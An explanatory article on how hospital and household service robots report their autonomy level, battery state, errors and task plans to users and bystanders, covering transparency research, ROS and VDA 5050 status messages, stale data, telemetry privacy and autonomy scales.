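# How service robots show users their autonomy level, battery, errors and task plan

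## What people cannot tell by watching a robot

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial manufacturing, such as delivery, cleaning, care or household work. Many hospitals now use them to move specimens, medication, linen, meals and sterile instruments, as Siwek and Świetlicka note in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026). People who work or live near such a robot need to know who or what is controlling it, how much energy it has left, what has gone wrong and what it will do next, but its body does not show these things.

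A robot that delivers medication to hospital wards may stop in a corridor with nothing visibly broken. Its battery may be nearly empty, a motor may have failed, or a parked bed may be in the way. The robot may be waiting for someone to unload it, a remote operator may be about to drive it from another building, or it may have finished its job. A nurse, a passing patient and a technician should each respond differently depending on the reason.

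| What may be true | Nurse | Patient | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | Send anything urgent by hand | Walk round it | Get it to a charger and find out why it ran down |
| Blocked path | Move the bed | Step aside if standing in the way | Nothing, unless it keeps happening at that spot |
| Motor fault | Take the medication out and report the fault | Keep clear | Come and repair it |
| Waiting for help | Go and unload it | Tell a member of staff | Nothing |
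| Remote operator taking over | Leave it alone | Keep clear, since it may move at any moment | Stay off the controls |
| Task finished | Nothing, or give it the next job | Nothing | Nothing |

A nurse who mistakes a motor fault for a routine pause leaves medication in a broken robot, and one who mistakes a remote takeover for a breakdown may be pushing the robot when it starts to drive. Robots stop for ordinary reasons. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), Siwek and Świetlicka point out that robots queue for lifts, chargers and cleaning stations, and that a robot that travels on its own can still need staff to load it, confirm receipt, sort out access problems and step in when a mission fails. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* reports that the TUG, a hospital delivery robot, had downtime because of problems with its power supply and cart. Staff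 often do not know what to do next. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a clinical supervisor said her staff were still unsure how to handle a robot that was off its dock or out of charge, and a colleague wanted a central number to call.

People watching a stopped robot cannot tell whether it is giving way to them or is stuck. Researchers call this the "halting problem", which is unrelated to the problem of that name in computing. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stops in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and they all stop too. After a few seconds with no sign of movement from the robot, the pedestrians start to walk around it. The robot then moves into the mother's new path, and she has to pull her child along to get past.

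Movement can also mislead. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026), a study of the people who tend robots during deployments, describes a help-desk robot that gestured while it talked to visitors. A rare software defect would freeze the conversation but leave the arms moving until somebody came to reset the robot. Once, the wrangler arrived to find the joints overheating. Because the arms also moved when the robot was working properly, a visitor across the hall had no reason to suspect a fault.

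### Users, bystanders and remote operators

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", meaning some ability to do its tasks from its own sensing without human intervention. Service robots work in homes or professional settings. ISO puts medical robots in a separate class, as medical electrical equipment, but a robot that works in a hospital can still be a service robot. ISO calls a manipulator that people operate entirely from a distance a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Many service robots are partly autonomous, driving themselves most of the time and handing over to a person when they get stuck.

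That person is the remote operator, who supervises the robot or controls it directly over a network from somewhere else. A user, trained or not, gives the robot tasks or relies on its work. The nurse waiting for the medication is a user even if she has never touched the robot. A bystander is near the robot without having asked for it, and has no app or account for it. The patient in the corridor is a bystander, as were the airport passengers. Bystanders usually have the least information about the robot, even though they may be the people closest to it.

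All of these people lack access to the robot's internal state, the facts in its software and hardware that nobody can see from outside. Giving them that access is usually called transparency, though definitions vary a good deal. The most useful one here comes from the working group that drafted IEEE 7001, a standard that grades the transparency of autonomous systems separately for different groups of people. In *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the group defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, be relevant to the causes of what the system did or decided, and come "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

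The working group's definition of transparency differs from others in requiring honesty. Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023), in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, cite a common alternative, which defines transparency as how much information a system gives the user about its current status. A robot that shows a green "ready" light when a motor has failed would be somewhat transparent under that definition, but not at all under the working group's, which rules out both false and deceptive information. Information can deceive even when it is literally correct. For example, "Delivery in progress" may be correct for a robot that has stood in the same corridor for half an hour, but it would still mislead people on the ward.

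### Four items that people should be able to check

Someone who sees a robot stopped in a corridor cannot tell its autonomy level, battery state, errors or task plan just by watching. The autonomy level is how sensing, deciding and acting are divided between the robot and people at a given moment. Many robots show it as an operating mode, such as automatic or remote-controlled. Battery information starts with the state of charge, which is the energy left as a share of what the battery holds when full. Error information covers what has gone wrong and what someone should do about it. The task plan is the robot's current goal and the steps that are done, in progress and still to come. Any of the four may explain the stop, and ruling out one does not rule out the others. For example, a robot with a full battery and no errors may be standing still because a remote operator is connecting.

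Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) give a similar list in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*. They argue that an end user should be able to ask for an accurate account of a robot's capabilities, its goals and its progress towards them, its sensory inputs, its reliability and any unexpected events. Goals and progress make up the task plan, and unexpected events include errors. The list does not mention energy by name, but energy belongs under capabilities because a robot can do less when its battery is low.

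A robot must meet four requirements for people to be able to check these items "at any time", and it can meet three and still fail the fourth.

The information has to be available on request. Winfield and colleagues would let a stakeholder ask about the system's status at a given moment or over a past period, with questions such as "Why were you late this morning?" The answer must also reach the person who needs it, and a patient cannot open a status page that requires a staff login. The information should remain available after a failure. A robot with a flat battery cannot light its own screen, so its last known state has to be stored outside the robot.

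The status shown to users has to be current. If the robot loses its network connection, a nurse's phone may keep showing "moving, 62%" long after the robot has stopped. A stale status like this is older than it appears and may no longer be true.

The person who receives information from a robot has to understand it. A motor controller's fault code, for example, is meaningful to a technician but not to the people on a hospital ward. Theodorou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without a technical background did not understand or remember information from sensors, though they could grasp basic ideas about how a learning system works.

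A robot's reports about itself also have to be true. Designers can make a robot faithfully report what its software has recorded, but ensuring that the report is true is harder because the software may be wrong. Some early designs alerted the user only when the robot classified its own behaviour as abnormal. Theodorou and colleagues object that this risks replacing one black box with another, because there is no guarantee that a robot will detect its own misbehaviour. They also concede that the idea has practical value. Detecting a problem is often easier than finding its cause, and a robot can report that its sensor readings no longer match its model of a corridor even if it cannot identify why.

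### Pushed and requested information

A robot can make information available at any time without displaying it constantly. Theodorou and colleagues warn that a system that always exposes everything to every kind of user may become unusable. A designer therefore has to decide which information the robot will send unasked (push) and which it will provide on request (pull).

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility. It sends an alert to every staff member's phone when it finds a hazard, such as a patient on the floor, or has an internal failure. The alerts are short because anyone who wants to know more can open an optional interface and ask for an explanation.

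Messages that a robot sends unprompted interrupt people. Siwek and Świetlicka replayed 33,079 transport requests from a university hospital in a simulation with assumed service times. Under a dispatch rule that takes account of staff support, 46% of robot missions began when no transporter (a worker who carries items around the hospital) was idle. Many of the robots' calls for help would therefore reach people who were already busy. Research they cite links interruptions of nurses to medication errors, and large volumes of device alarms to alarm fatigue. A vague message makes this worse, since the recipient is interrupted and still has to investigate. One robot in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) signals an internal failure with a pulsing red light, crossed arms and the words "Error, something went wrong", which gets attention but doesn't tell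 a nurse whether to fetch a technician.

Information that a robot gives only on request interrupts nobody, but people have to know there is something to ask. The visitors who saw the help-desk robot waving its arms would not have thought to ask it. It therefore makes sense for a robot to volunteer whatever a particular person needs to act on soon, and to give the rest on request.

Bystanders can also look up information themselves if the robot gives them a way to do it. The street robot in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) had a peephole through which passers-by could read what it was uncertain about, without needing an account. Passers-by helped the robot 29 times, and 27 of those times they had looked through the peephole first. One person looked, went round to clear leaves from the robot's path and came back to report that they were gone. One participant, however, thought a robot should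 be plainly on or off and not display uncertainty.

### What, why and what next

Situation awareness, a concept from the study of pilots and other operators, describes what a person needs in order to act well in a changing situation. The engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". A nurse who sees only that a robot has stopped beside a bed has very little to act on. The nurse also needs to understand that the bed is blocking the robot and foresee that the medication will be late.

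Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned this into a model of what a machine should tell its operator. The US Army Research Laboratory published their report, which has military robots in mind, but the model carries over easily. Its levels match Endsley's, and the corridor robot could display one message for each:

- Level 1 covers what the robot is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions. "Delivering medication to Ward 4. Stopped."
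- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it is working under. "A bed is in the corridor and the gap is too narrow."
- Level 3 covers what it expects next, with the chance of failure and any uncertainty. "Waiting two minutes, then taking the east lift. Arrival about 14:10, later if the lift is busy."

In Endsley's model, each level builds on the one below, so nobody can project a situation without first comprehending it. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, and not every situation calls for all of them. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. The nurse is often in that position. She wants to know whether the medication is coming and when, and doesn't need to know the width of the gap. The technician who keeps finding robots stopped at the same corner most needs the reason. Extra levels also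 mean extra reading, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a display unless the design compensates.

A message with all three levels can still leave out the most useful sentence, which here is "Please move the bed." The review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) covers this gap by adding two items to the usual what, why and what next: when and why the robot fails, and how to correct the error.

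Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, makes a different distinction, between what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings (robot-to-human transparency) and what it conveys about its understanding of the human (robot-of-human transparency). His example of robot-to-human transparency is a search-and-rescue robot hovering in one spot. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who believes it should be flying home will suspect a fault. Robot-of-human transparency includes the robot's estimate of whether a person is tired or overloaded, and its understanding of who is responsible for which tasks and at what level of autonomy it is working. Autonomy level therefore differs from battery, errors and task plan because it describes the person's share of the work as well as the robot's. Alonso and de la Puente observe that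 the term "robot-of-human" never caught on widely, but the distinction is useful.

### Trust that matches the robot

The aim of transparency should be calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the robot can do, so that people rely on it when they should and not otherwise. Designers often hope instead that transparency will make people trust a robot more.

Suppose the display estimates delivery by 14:10, and the nurse must either rely on that or send a porter. Her trust is calibrated if she relies on an accurate estimate or sends the porter when the estimate is wrong. Chen and colleagues call the second case "proper disuse". Relying on a wrong estimate is overtrust, which leads to what researchers call misuse. Sending the porter when the robot would have arrived on time is disuse, which Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation* as when people "reject the capabilities of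 automation". They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, a ward may sensibly trust the same robot with linen but not with an urgent blood sample.

Observers cannot tell whether someone's refusal to use a robot is disuse unless they know how reliable the robot is. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, quotes an employee who had given up on them: "If I want something done, I will do it myself." The employee complained that the robots made errors and did not do as they were told. If they failed often enough, doing the job by hand was the right decision.

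Knowing how reliable a robot is on average is not enough either. Siwek and Świetlicka assume in their simulation that a fault strikes 2% of robot missions and takes 12 minutes on average to clear. A nurse working with such a robot would rightly learn to depend on it, but she could not tell from experience that today's delivery was one of the faulty ones. She could learn that only from current information about this robot on this trip, and such information should sometimes lower her trust. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use the term "justified trust" in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* for much the same reason. If the robot's screen shows that it lacks the charge to reach Ward 4, the nurse should stop counting on it for this delivery until it has recharged.

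## How the robot's software turns raw data into a status report

Several programs turn electrical readings into a status such as "Low battery". Suppose the hospital robot's battery is running down during a delivery. The software goes through roughly the following steps, though one program may do several of them.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component reading | Electronics measure the battery, and software estimates its charge | 24.3 V, 18% |
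| Health check | A program compares the reading with set limits | 18% is under the 20% limit, so it raises a warning |
| Aggregation | Another program gathers the results for all components | Battery: warning. Motors and sensors: OK |
| Translation | Software combines the results with the current task and puts them into words | "Battery low. Will finish this delivery, then charge." |
| Transmission | The robot sends the status over the network | A message to the hospital's server |
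| Display | A screen, phone or light shows it | The nurse's phone |

A nurse using the robot sees only the final status report, so if it is wrong, she cannot tell whether the cause is a bad sensor, a badly chosen limit or a slow network.

### Status messages inside the robot

Many developers build robots on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source set of tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. A ROS robot runs many small programs, called nodes, that exchange messages over named channels called topics. The message definitions are public, so anyone can see what a raw status message looks like.

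The usual format for a health check is ROS's *DiagnosticStatus*. It covers one component and holds a name, a hardware identifier, a line of text, any number of labelled values and a level, which is OK (0), WARN (1), ERROR (2) or STALE (3). A companion format, which Foote documents in *diagnostic msgs*, combines reports for many components into one timestamped list.

A program that has crashed cannot report its own crash, so the aggregator, which collects the status reports, sets a component's level to STALE when its reports stop arriving. If a sensor fails, its driver program may still be running and can send a warning or an error. Unlike ERROR, which means a known problem, STALE means that the component's condition is unknown. If a display keeps a component green because its last report was OK, users cannot tell that its condition is now unknown.

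Some status formats are for other programs to read. The definition of ROS's *HealthStatus* describes it as an indicator "for robot consumption", whereas diagnostics are "for human consumption", which mostly means engineers. *HealthStatus* uses the same four numbers as diagnostics, but its level 3 also covers a component that has not started yet, so software that merges the two formats could show a component as lost when it is only starting up. ROS also has a compact diagnostic message that contains only numeric codes, so another program needs a table to turn a code into "left wheel motor".

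The ROS battery message, `BatteryState`, contains voltage, current, temperature, charge and capacity, and whether the battery is charging. Its `percentage` field gives the state of charge on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot has no measurement, the field holds NaN ("not a number"), which software must not display as zero.

While a robot drives to a goal, Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS, reports the distance remaining, the estimated time remaining, the time elapsed and the number of recoveries. A recovery is a manoeuvre, such as backing up, that the robot tries when it is stuck. Nav2 normally estimates the time remaining by dividing the remaining distance by the current speed. With 30 m to go, the estimate for a robot moving at 1 m/s is 30 seconds, but it jumps to five minutes if the robot slows to 0.1 m/s behind a trolley. The estimate also leaves out any wait for a lift. A smoothed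 arrival time, and a warning when the number of recoveries starts to climb, would be more useful to a nurse.

Sobi, a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover, has a monitoring system that covers most of these steps. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that check whether each program answers a ping (a short test message), whether important topics publish at the expected rate, and whether the clocks of the robot's computers agree. The rate check matters because a program can answer a ping after it has stopped producing useful data, much as the help-desk robot kept waving its arms after its conversation software had frozen. Each monitor has its own warning and error ranges, and all monitors send their results to one topic. Another program reads that topic and restarts or repairs whatever has failed.

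If Sobi still cannot navigate or work out where it is, it sends its supervisors an instant message with a link. There, a supervisor can drive the robot using its cameras or mark its position on a map, which usually takes less than a minute. The other supervisors then get an all-clear. The software turns the fault into a request that a person can act on, so supervisors don't have to interpret a list of warnings.

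### VDA 5050: the message robots send to fleet software

A hospital with robots from three manufacturers needs them all to report in the same format. The German car industry association (VDA) and the engineering association VDMA developed VDA 5050, a voluntary specification for this. It defines the messages between mobile robots and fleet control, the software that assigns their jobs and manages traffic. The current release is version 3.0.0, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). The specification is designed for material transport, mainly in factories and warehouses, but a hospital delivery robot does much the same work.

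Each robot publishes a state message through a server called a broker, which passes it on to fleet control. Everything goes into one message so that the battery reading, the errors and the progress of the job stay synchronised. These are the main fields:

| Item | Fields |
|---|---|
| Autonomy level | `operatingMode` |
| Battery | `powerSupply`, containing `stateOfCharge`, `batteryVoltage`, `batteryCurrent`, `batteryHealth`, `charging` and `range` |
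| Errors | `errors`, containing `errorType`, `errorLevel`, `errorDescription`, `errorHint` and `errorReferences` |
| Task plan | `orderId`, `lastNodeId`, `nodeStates`, `edgeStates`, `actionStates` |
| Whether it is moving or stopped | `driving`, `paused`, `safetyState` |
| Connection | `connectionState`, in a separate message |

The robot reports one of seven operating modes. In `AUTOMATIC`, fleet control has full control of the robot. In `SEMIAUTOMATIC`, a person controls the speed while the steering stays automatic. A person can drive the robot in both `INTERVENED` and `MANUAL`, but it keeps its order and can resume it afterwards only in `INTERVENED`; in `MANUAL` it clears the order. A nurse who sees only "under manual control" would not know whether her delivery order still exists. The other modes are `STARTUP`, `SERVICE` and `TEACH_IN`, which is used, for example, to teach the robot a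 map. Values may be incomplete or invalid during `STARTUP`, so a screen should not show them until startup ends.

In VDA 5050, `stateOfCharge` gives the battery level from 0 to 100, and `range` estimates how many metres the robot can still drive. ROS reports battery level as a fraction, so the conversion software has to turn 0.62 into 62. Without this step, a well-charged battery would appear nearly empty. VDA 5050 also does not support NaN, so the software needs another way to handle a missing measurement. If it sends 0, the battery will appear flat to fleet control. A robot may report `charging` as "false" only when it is available to take orders, so "true" does not always mean that current is flowing.

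**Errors.** The four error levels describe what the robot can still do:

- `WARNING`: the robot can continue, and nobody needs to act at once. A dirty laser scanner is an example.
- `URGENT`: the robot can continue but needs immediate attention, for instance because its battery is low.
- `CRITICAL`: the robot cannot continue its order but could accept a new one, for instance after trying to pick up an object that is not there.
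- `FATAL`: the robot can do neither and needs a person, for instance because it has lost track of where it is.

ROS has only one level above a warning, so the level alone doesn't determine whether conversion software should report a ROS error as `CRITICAL` or `FATAL`. The choice also depends on whether the robot could take another job.

VDA 5050 describes a route as nodes (points) joined by edges (the stretches between them). `nodeStates` and `edgeStates` list what the robot has yet to travel, and the robot removes each node as it passes. A `released` flag marks the part of the route that fleet control has cleared the robot to drive; the rest is provisional. A robot with no fault may therefore be standing still because fleet control has not released the next stretch. `actionStates` lists jobs such as picking up a load, each with a status such as `WAITING`, `RUNNING` or `FAILED`.

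The state message gives fleet control most of what it needs to manage robots, but a person on the ward would struggle with it. Suppose a parked bed makes the next node unreachable. The robot reports `NODE_UNREACHABLE` at level `CRITICAL`, and the specification then requires it to wait for instructions and not try that node again. If a nurse moves the bed and leaves, the robot may stay where it is. She needs a message such as "The way to Ward 4 is blocked. Clear the corridor, then call dispatch to restart the delivery."

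The optional `errorHint` field could hold that sentence, and VDA lets manufacturers add translations, but someone has to write it and know the local phone number. The standard state fields also do not name the person driving, give an arrival time for the whole delivery or include a message for bystanders. Software must match node identifiers such as "node7" to places before people on a ward can understand them.

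MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, published a simpler standard in 2021. The first version lets robots from different manufacturers share their identity, location, speed, battery percentage, remaining running time, error codes and destinations. A single `operationalState` field has values such as "navigating", "charging", "waiting" and "manualOverride". These are closer to words a user would recognise than most VDA 5050 fields, but "waiting" leaves out what the robot is waiting for. The main difference from VDA 5050 is that the first MassRobotics version only lets robots share information and doesn't cover sending them orders.

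### How old is the status?

A VDA 5050 robot must send its state when certain things change, such as its operating mode, its errors or the last node it reached, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. A change in position or state of charge alone does not trigger a message.

Take a robot that drives down a long corridor at 1 m/s and meets only this minimum. Just before the next message arrives, the position on the screen is 30 seconds old:

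1 m/s × 30 s = 30 m

The robot may be 30 m from where the screen shows it, which in a hospital could be another ward. State messages are also sent on a "best effort" basis, so the network may lose one without resending it, and the possible error then grows to 60 m. Robots can publish their position more often on an optional `visualization` topic, so the error will be smaller in many systems.

If the connection drops altogether, the robot keeps its order and drives on to the last released node. After 90 seconds without contact, a robot moving at 1 m/s could have travelled 90 m, but if only 40 m of its route was released, it should be no more than 40 m further along. That limit no longer holds if somebody pushes the robot or drives it by hand.

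The screen should therefore stop showing "Moving, 62%" as if it were current. It could instead show "No contact for 4 minutes. Last seen near Lift B at 14:02, battery 62%", which is accurate, gives a nurse a place to start looking, and is harder to miss than a small grey icon in a corner.

Software calculates the age of a status by subtracting the status's timestamp from the current time. Each VDA 5050 message carries a timestamp and a `headerId` that goes up by one each time, so a gap in the numbers reveals a lost message. If the robot's clock is two minutes fast, a two-minute-old status will look new, which is one reason to compare clocks as Sobi does. A new message can also contain an old measurement, for example when the battery sensor has failed and the software keeps repeating its last value. Ideally, each important reading should include the time it was measured.

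Receivers also need a way to detect when a robot has stopped sending messages. A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at regular intervals to show it is still connected. VDA 5050 uses a messaging system called MQTT, in which the robot and the broker exchange heartbeats. The broker treats the connection as dead if it receives nothing from the robot for one and a half times the agreed interval. With a 60-second interval, a screen could show a robot as connected for 90 seconds after contact was lost.

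When the robot connects, it also gives the broker a "last will", a message with `connectionState` set to `CONNECTION_BROKEN`. The broker publishes this message if the connection ends unexpectedly. Because the robot wrote it in advance, its timestamp is always out of date, so a screen should use the message's arrival time instead. The other connection states are `ONLINE`, `OFFLINE` for a planned disconnection, and `HIBERNATING` for a robot that has stopped sending its state to save power.

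`ONLINE` means only that the connection works. VDA tells fleet control not to use it to check a robot's health. The program that handles heartbeats may keep running after the navigation software has crashed, so a display should show a robot as working normally only if the connection is live and a recent state message has arrived.

### Reporting a crash of the main computer

If one computer drives the robot, runs the health checks and controls the screen, a crash can stop all three. The screen may go dark or freeze on "Delivery in progress". A robot therefore needs a way to report its status without the main computer.

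Sobi has four computers, including one in the wheeled base, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) that runs the speaker, ears and LED panel, and another small computer that handles camera images. In a robot with this layout, the lights could still work after the main computer had failed. The usual way to detect such a failure is a watchdog, a timer on a separate controller that the main computer must reset every second or so. If the resets stop for any reason, the controller switches the display to a fixed message such as "Not working. Please call 4417."

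When the battery is completely flat, a watchdog cannot help either, and people depend on records outside the robot. Stuede and colleagues continuously store Sobi's relevant messages on an external server, and in a VDA 5050 system the broker can report the lost connection without input from the robot. A passer-by without access to the server sees neither, but can call a phone number printed on the robot's body. Such a number would also have helped the care home staff who wanted a central number to call.

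### Who else receives the data

A status report sent to a nurse's phone may also go to the hospital's IT department, the company that runs the fleet software and the robot's manufacturer. Engineers use the term telemetry for data that a machine sends to a remote recipient. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, describes telemetry and remote updates as a standard part of humanoid robots today. With telemetry, a manufacturer can notice the same motor overheating in 50 robots and fix the fault before more robots fail. But owners do not always know that their robots are sending this data.

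The best-documented case is the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart, analysed its software and captured outgoing messages just before the robot encrypted them. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and was configured to send a status report every 300 seconds. One report gave a battery charge of 44%, the voltage of each battery cell, the position and temperature of the joints, and a list of running services. This is ordinary diagnostic data, much like the contents of a ROS message. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent, no way to opt out and no light or sound to show that the robot was sending data.

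The evidence that the robot also sent sound and pictures is much weaker. The report's abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but in a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection could not confirm this. The G1 has microphones, a camera and software that can stream video, but it sent only 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes. That is an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, far too little for continuous video. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but that cannot be an average, because it would come to about 77 megabytes over the same period. Status reports of 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes account for only part of the traffic, and what the rest contained is unknown.

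Unitree gives a different account. iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* reports the company as saying that a robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, once someone has set it up and authorised it to connect. Unitree said the servers were in Singapore or the customer's own country, while Mayoral-Vilches located them in China. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that it collects no "private or sensitive data" without authorisation. Much depends on what counts as authorisation, since an owner who connects a robot to Wi-Fi to use its app has not obviously agreed to send the manufacturer a report every five minutes.

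Researchers had earlier found an undisclosed remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that they could not tell whether it was deliberate or just "sloppy programming". Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026 on national security grounds. Beijing accused the US of protectionism.

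Showing a robot's status openly can conflict with privacy and security, because data about a robot is often also data about people. A cleaning robot's schedule can reveal when a family is out, and a delivery robot's destination can reveal which patient is getting which drug. A corridor screen can show "Delivering, on time" to everyone and the patient's name only to staff who log in.

Remote access also brings security problems, since a stranger may be able to use the owner's channel to check the robot or take control of it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's online service, which would unlock a G1's security key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree had fixed the flaw by August 2026. VDA 5050 does not cover cybersecurity, so whoever sets up the broker has to decide who may read a robot's status and who may send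 it orders. These should be separate permissions, because a nurse checking the robot by phone needs to see its status but rarely needs to send it orders.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the data, but it can also stop the owner from doing so. On the G1, encrypted settings files made it hard for owners to see or change where their robot sent its reports. A manufacturer could keep the encryption and still give the owner a readable copy of each report and a switch to turn reporting off.

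Without such a switch, owners can only block the connection themselves. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches suggests putting Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth. Full isolation disables some of the robot's functions, and if the app gets its information through the manufacturer's servers, the phone also stops showing the battery level and error messages. An app that reads the robot's status directly over the local network would still show both.

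## Autonomy level: who or what is in control

A person in another building may be controlling a robot that has a network connection. When the robot reaches for a cup, a nurse or a dinner guest cannot tell whether software or a remote operator chose the movement. The difference matters because an operator can see and hear the people in the room, and a remotely controlled robot may react late or freeze if the connection drops.

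### Scales of autonomy

The best-known autonomy scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises the scale as running from a machine that only does what its operator requires, through machines that offer options, to a machine that makes every decision itself.

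Suppose a home robot has just filled a dishwasher. In the version of the scale that researchers usually quote, a level 4 robot suggests starting the machine and leaves the decision to the owner. A level 5 robot starts it once she agrees. A level 6 robot gives her a limited time to object, for example by saying "Starting in one minute unless you cancel." From level 7 the robot starts the dishwasher without asking, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether it tells her afterwards. At level 7 it always does, at level 8 it does if she asks, and at level 9 it does only if its software decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to her. An owner who mutes her robot's notifications may therefore move it from level 7 to level 8, even though it does the same housework.

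This scale mainly describes decisions, but a robot also has to perceive things and move. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a later model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own autonomy level. For example, a robot might find dirty mugs by itself but need permission to pick them up.

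Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) adapted these ideas to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They ask who does the sensing, the planning and the acting, and they define ten levels from manual work to full autonomy. Here are eight of them, applied to moving dirty mugs from the living room to the dishwasher:

| Level | What the person does | What the robot does |
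|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Watches through the cameras and steers every movement | Moves as instructed, perhaps helping with its grip |
| Assisted teleoperation | Steers as before | Steps in to avoid hitting the table |
| Batch processing | Decides which mugs to move and in what order, then presses start | Carries out the list |
| Decision support | Chooses a plan | Suggests plans and carries out the chosen one |
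| Shared control with robot initiative | Helps when asked | Does the whole job, but asks for help if a mug will not fit |
| Executive control | Gives the goal: "Clear the mugs" | Finds the mugs, plans the work and does it |
| Supervisory control | Watches throughout and can override | Does everything unless overridden |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | Does everything |

Supervisory control is the second-highest autonomy level, yet a person monitors the robot the whole time. Someone may therefore still be watching through the cameras of a highly autonomous robot, and a display has to show this separately from the autonomy level.

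### Why a single number misleads

"Semi-autonomous" can describe a robot that walks by itself while an operator controls its hands, or one that a person drives around but that grasps objects automatically. Someone about to pass the robot a hot drink needs to know who or what controls its hands, because an operator working through cameras may close the grip late.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a system that lets people control kitchen robots with eye movements and brain signals. Its three autonomy levels are unevenly spaced. At the lowest level, users steer the robot around the room, select each object and order each action. At the middle level, the robot takes over little besides navigation. Users look at a landmark and the robot drives there, but they still select the objects and order the actions. At the highest level, users choose a food or drink and the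 robot does the rest.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that hospitals report four things instead of a single autonomy label: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the robot and remains accountable. The last may matter most on a ward. Two delivery robots may drive equally well, but if a nurse can stop one and only a distant dispatcher can stop the other, staff need to know which is which. The systematic review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* also examines autonomy function by function.

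A robot's autonomy also depends on whose control is being considered. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes an account by Castelfranchi in which a machine that needs someone's help with a task is not autonomous from that person for that task, though it may be for others. A home robot can be fully autonomous from its owner, who gives it no commands all afternoon, while depending on the manufacturer's operator for every movement. The owner's app would mislead her if it showed "Automatic" because she was not controlling the robot.

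A short profile avoids most of these problems:

- Walking: automatic
- Hands: operator at the manufacturer, until about 15:30
- Cameras and microphones: the operator can see and hear you
- To stop the robot: press the red button, or use the app

### A robot with three selectable levels

Some robots let the user choose the level. Schwarz, Stückler and Behnke, in *Mobile Teleoperation Interfaces with Adjustable Autonomy for Personal Service Robots*, describe a handheld interface that their group at the University of Bonn built for its household robots. It has three levels:

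- **Body:** the user steers the wheels, the grippers and the direction of the robot's gaze. The robot still avoids obstacles, so this is closest to assisted teleoperation in Beer, Fisk and Rogers' framework.
- **Skill:** the user sets a destination on a map or picks an object in the camera image, and the robot works out the movements.
- **Task:** the user strings skills together into an errand, such as fetching a drink from another room and handing it over.

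The group wants people to use the highest level that works, because steering a robot by hand is tedious. The higher levels also need less data, so a slow connection is less of a problem. At the skill and task levels, the robot detects and reports failures, and the user then chooses which lower level to use. The screen can limit the user to actions that are possible at that moment, so she learns what the robot can do without reading a manual.

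In a demonstration at the 2012 RoboCup, an international robotics competition, a user sent the robot Cosero to fetch a particular drink. Cosero drove to where the drink should have been, but the drink was missing. The user switched to the skill level, looked at the live picture of the table and chose another drink, which Cosero grasped and brought back. The user knew that the autonomy level had changed during the errand because she had changed it, but a person standing at the table would have seen only a robot that paused and then picked something up.

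The evidence for this design is a jury's favourable assessment and several competition wins. These results show that the interface worked for skilled users, but not how easily an untrained user would pick the right autonomy level when something goes wrong.

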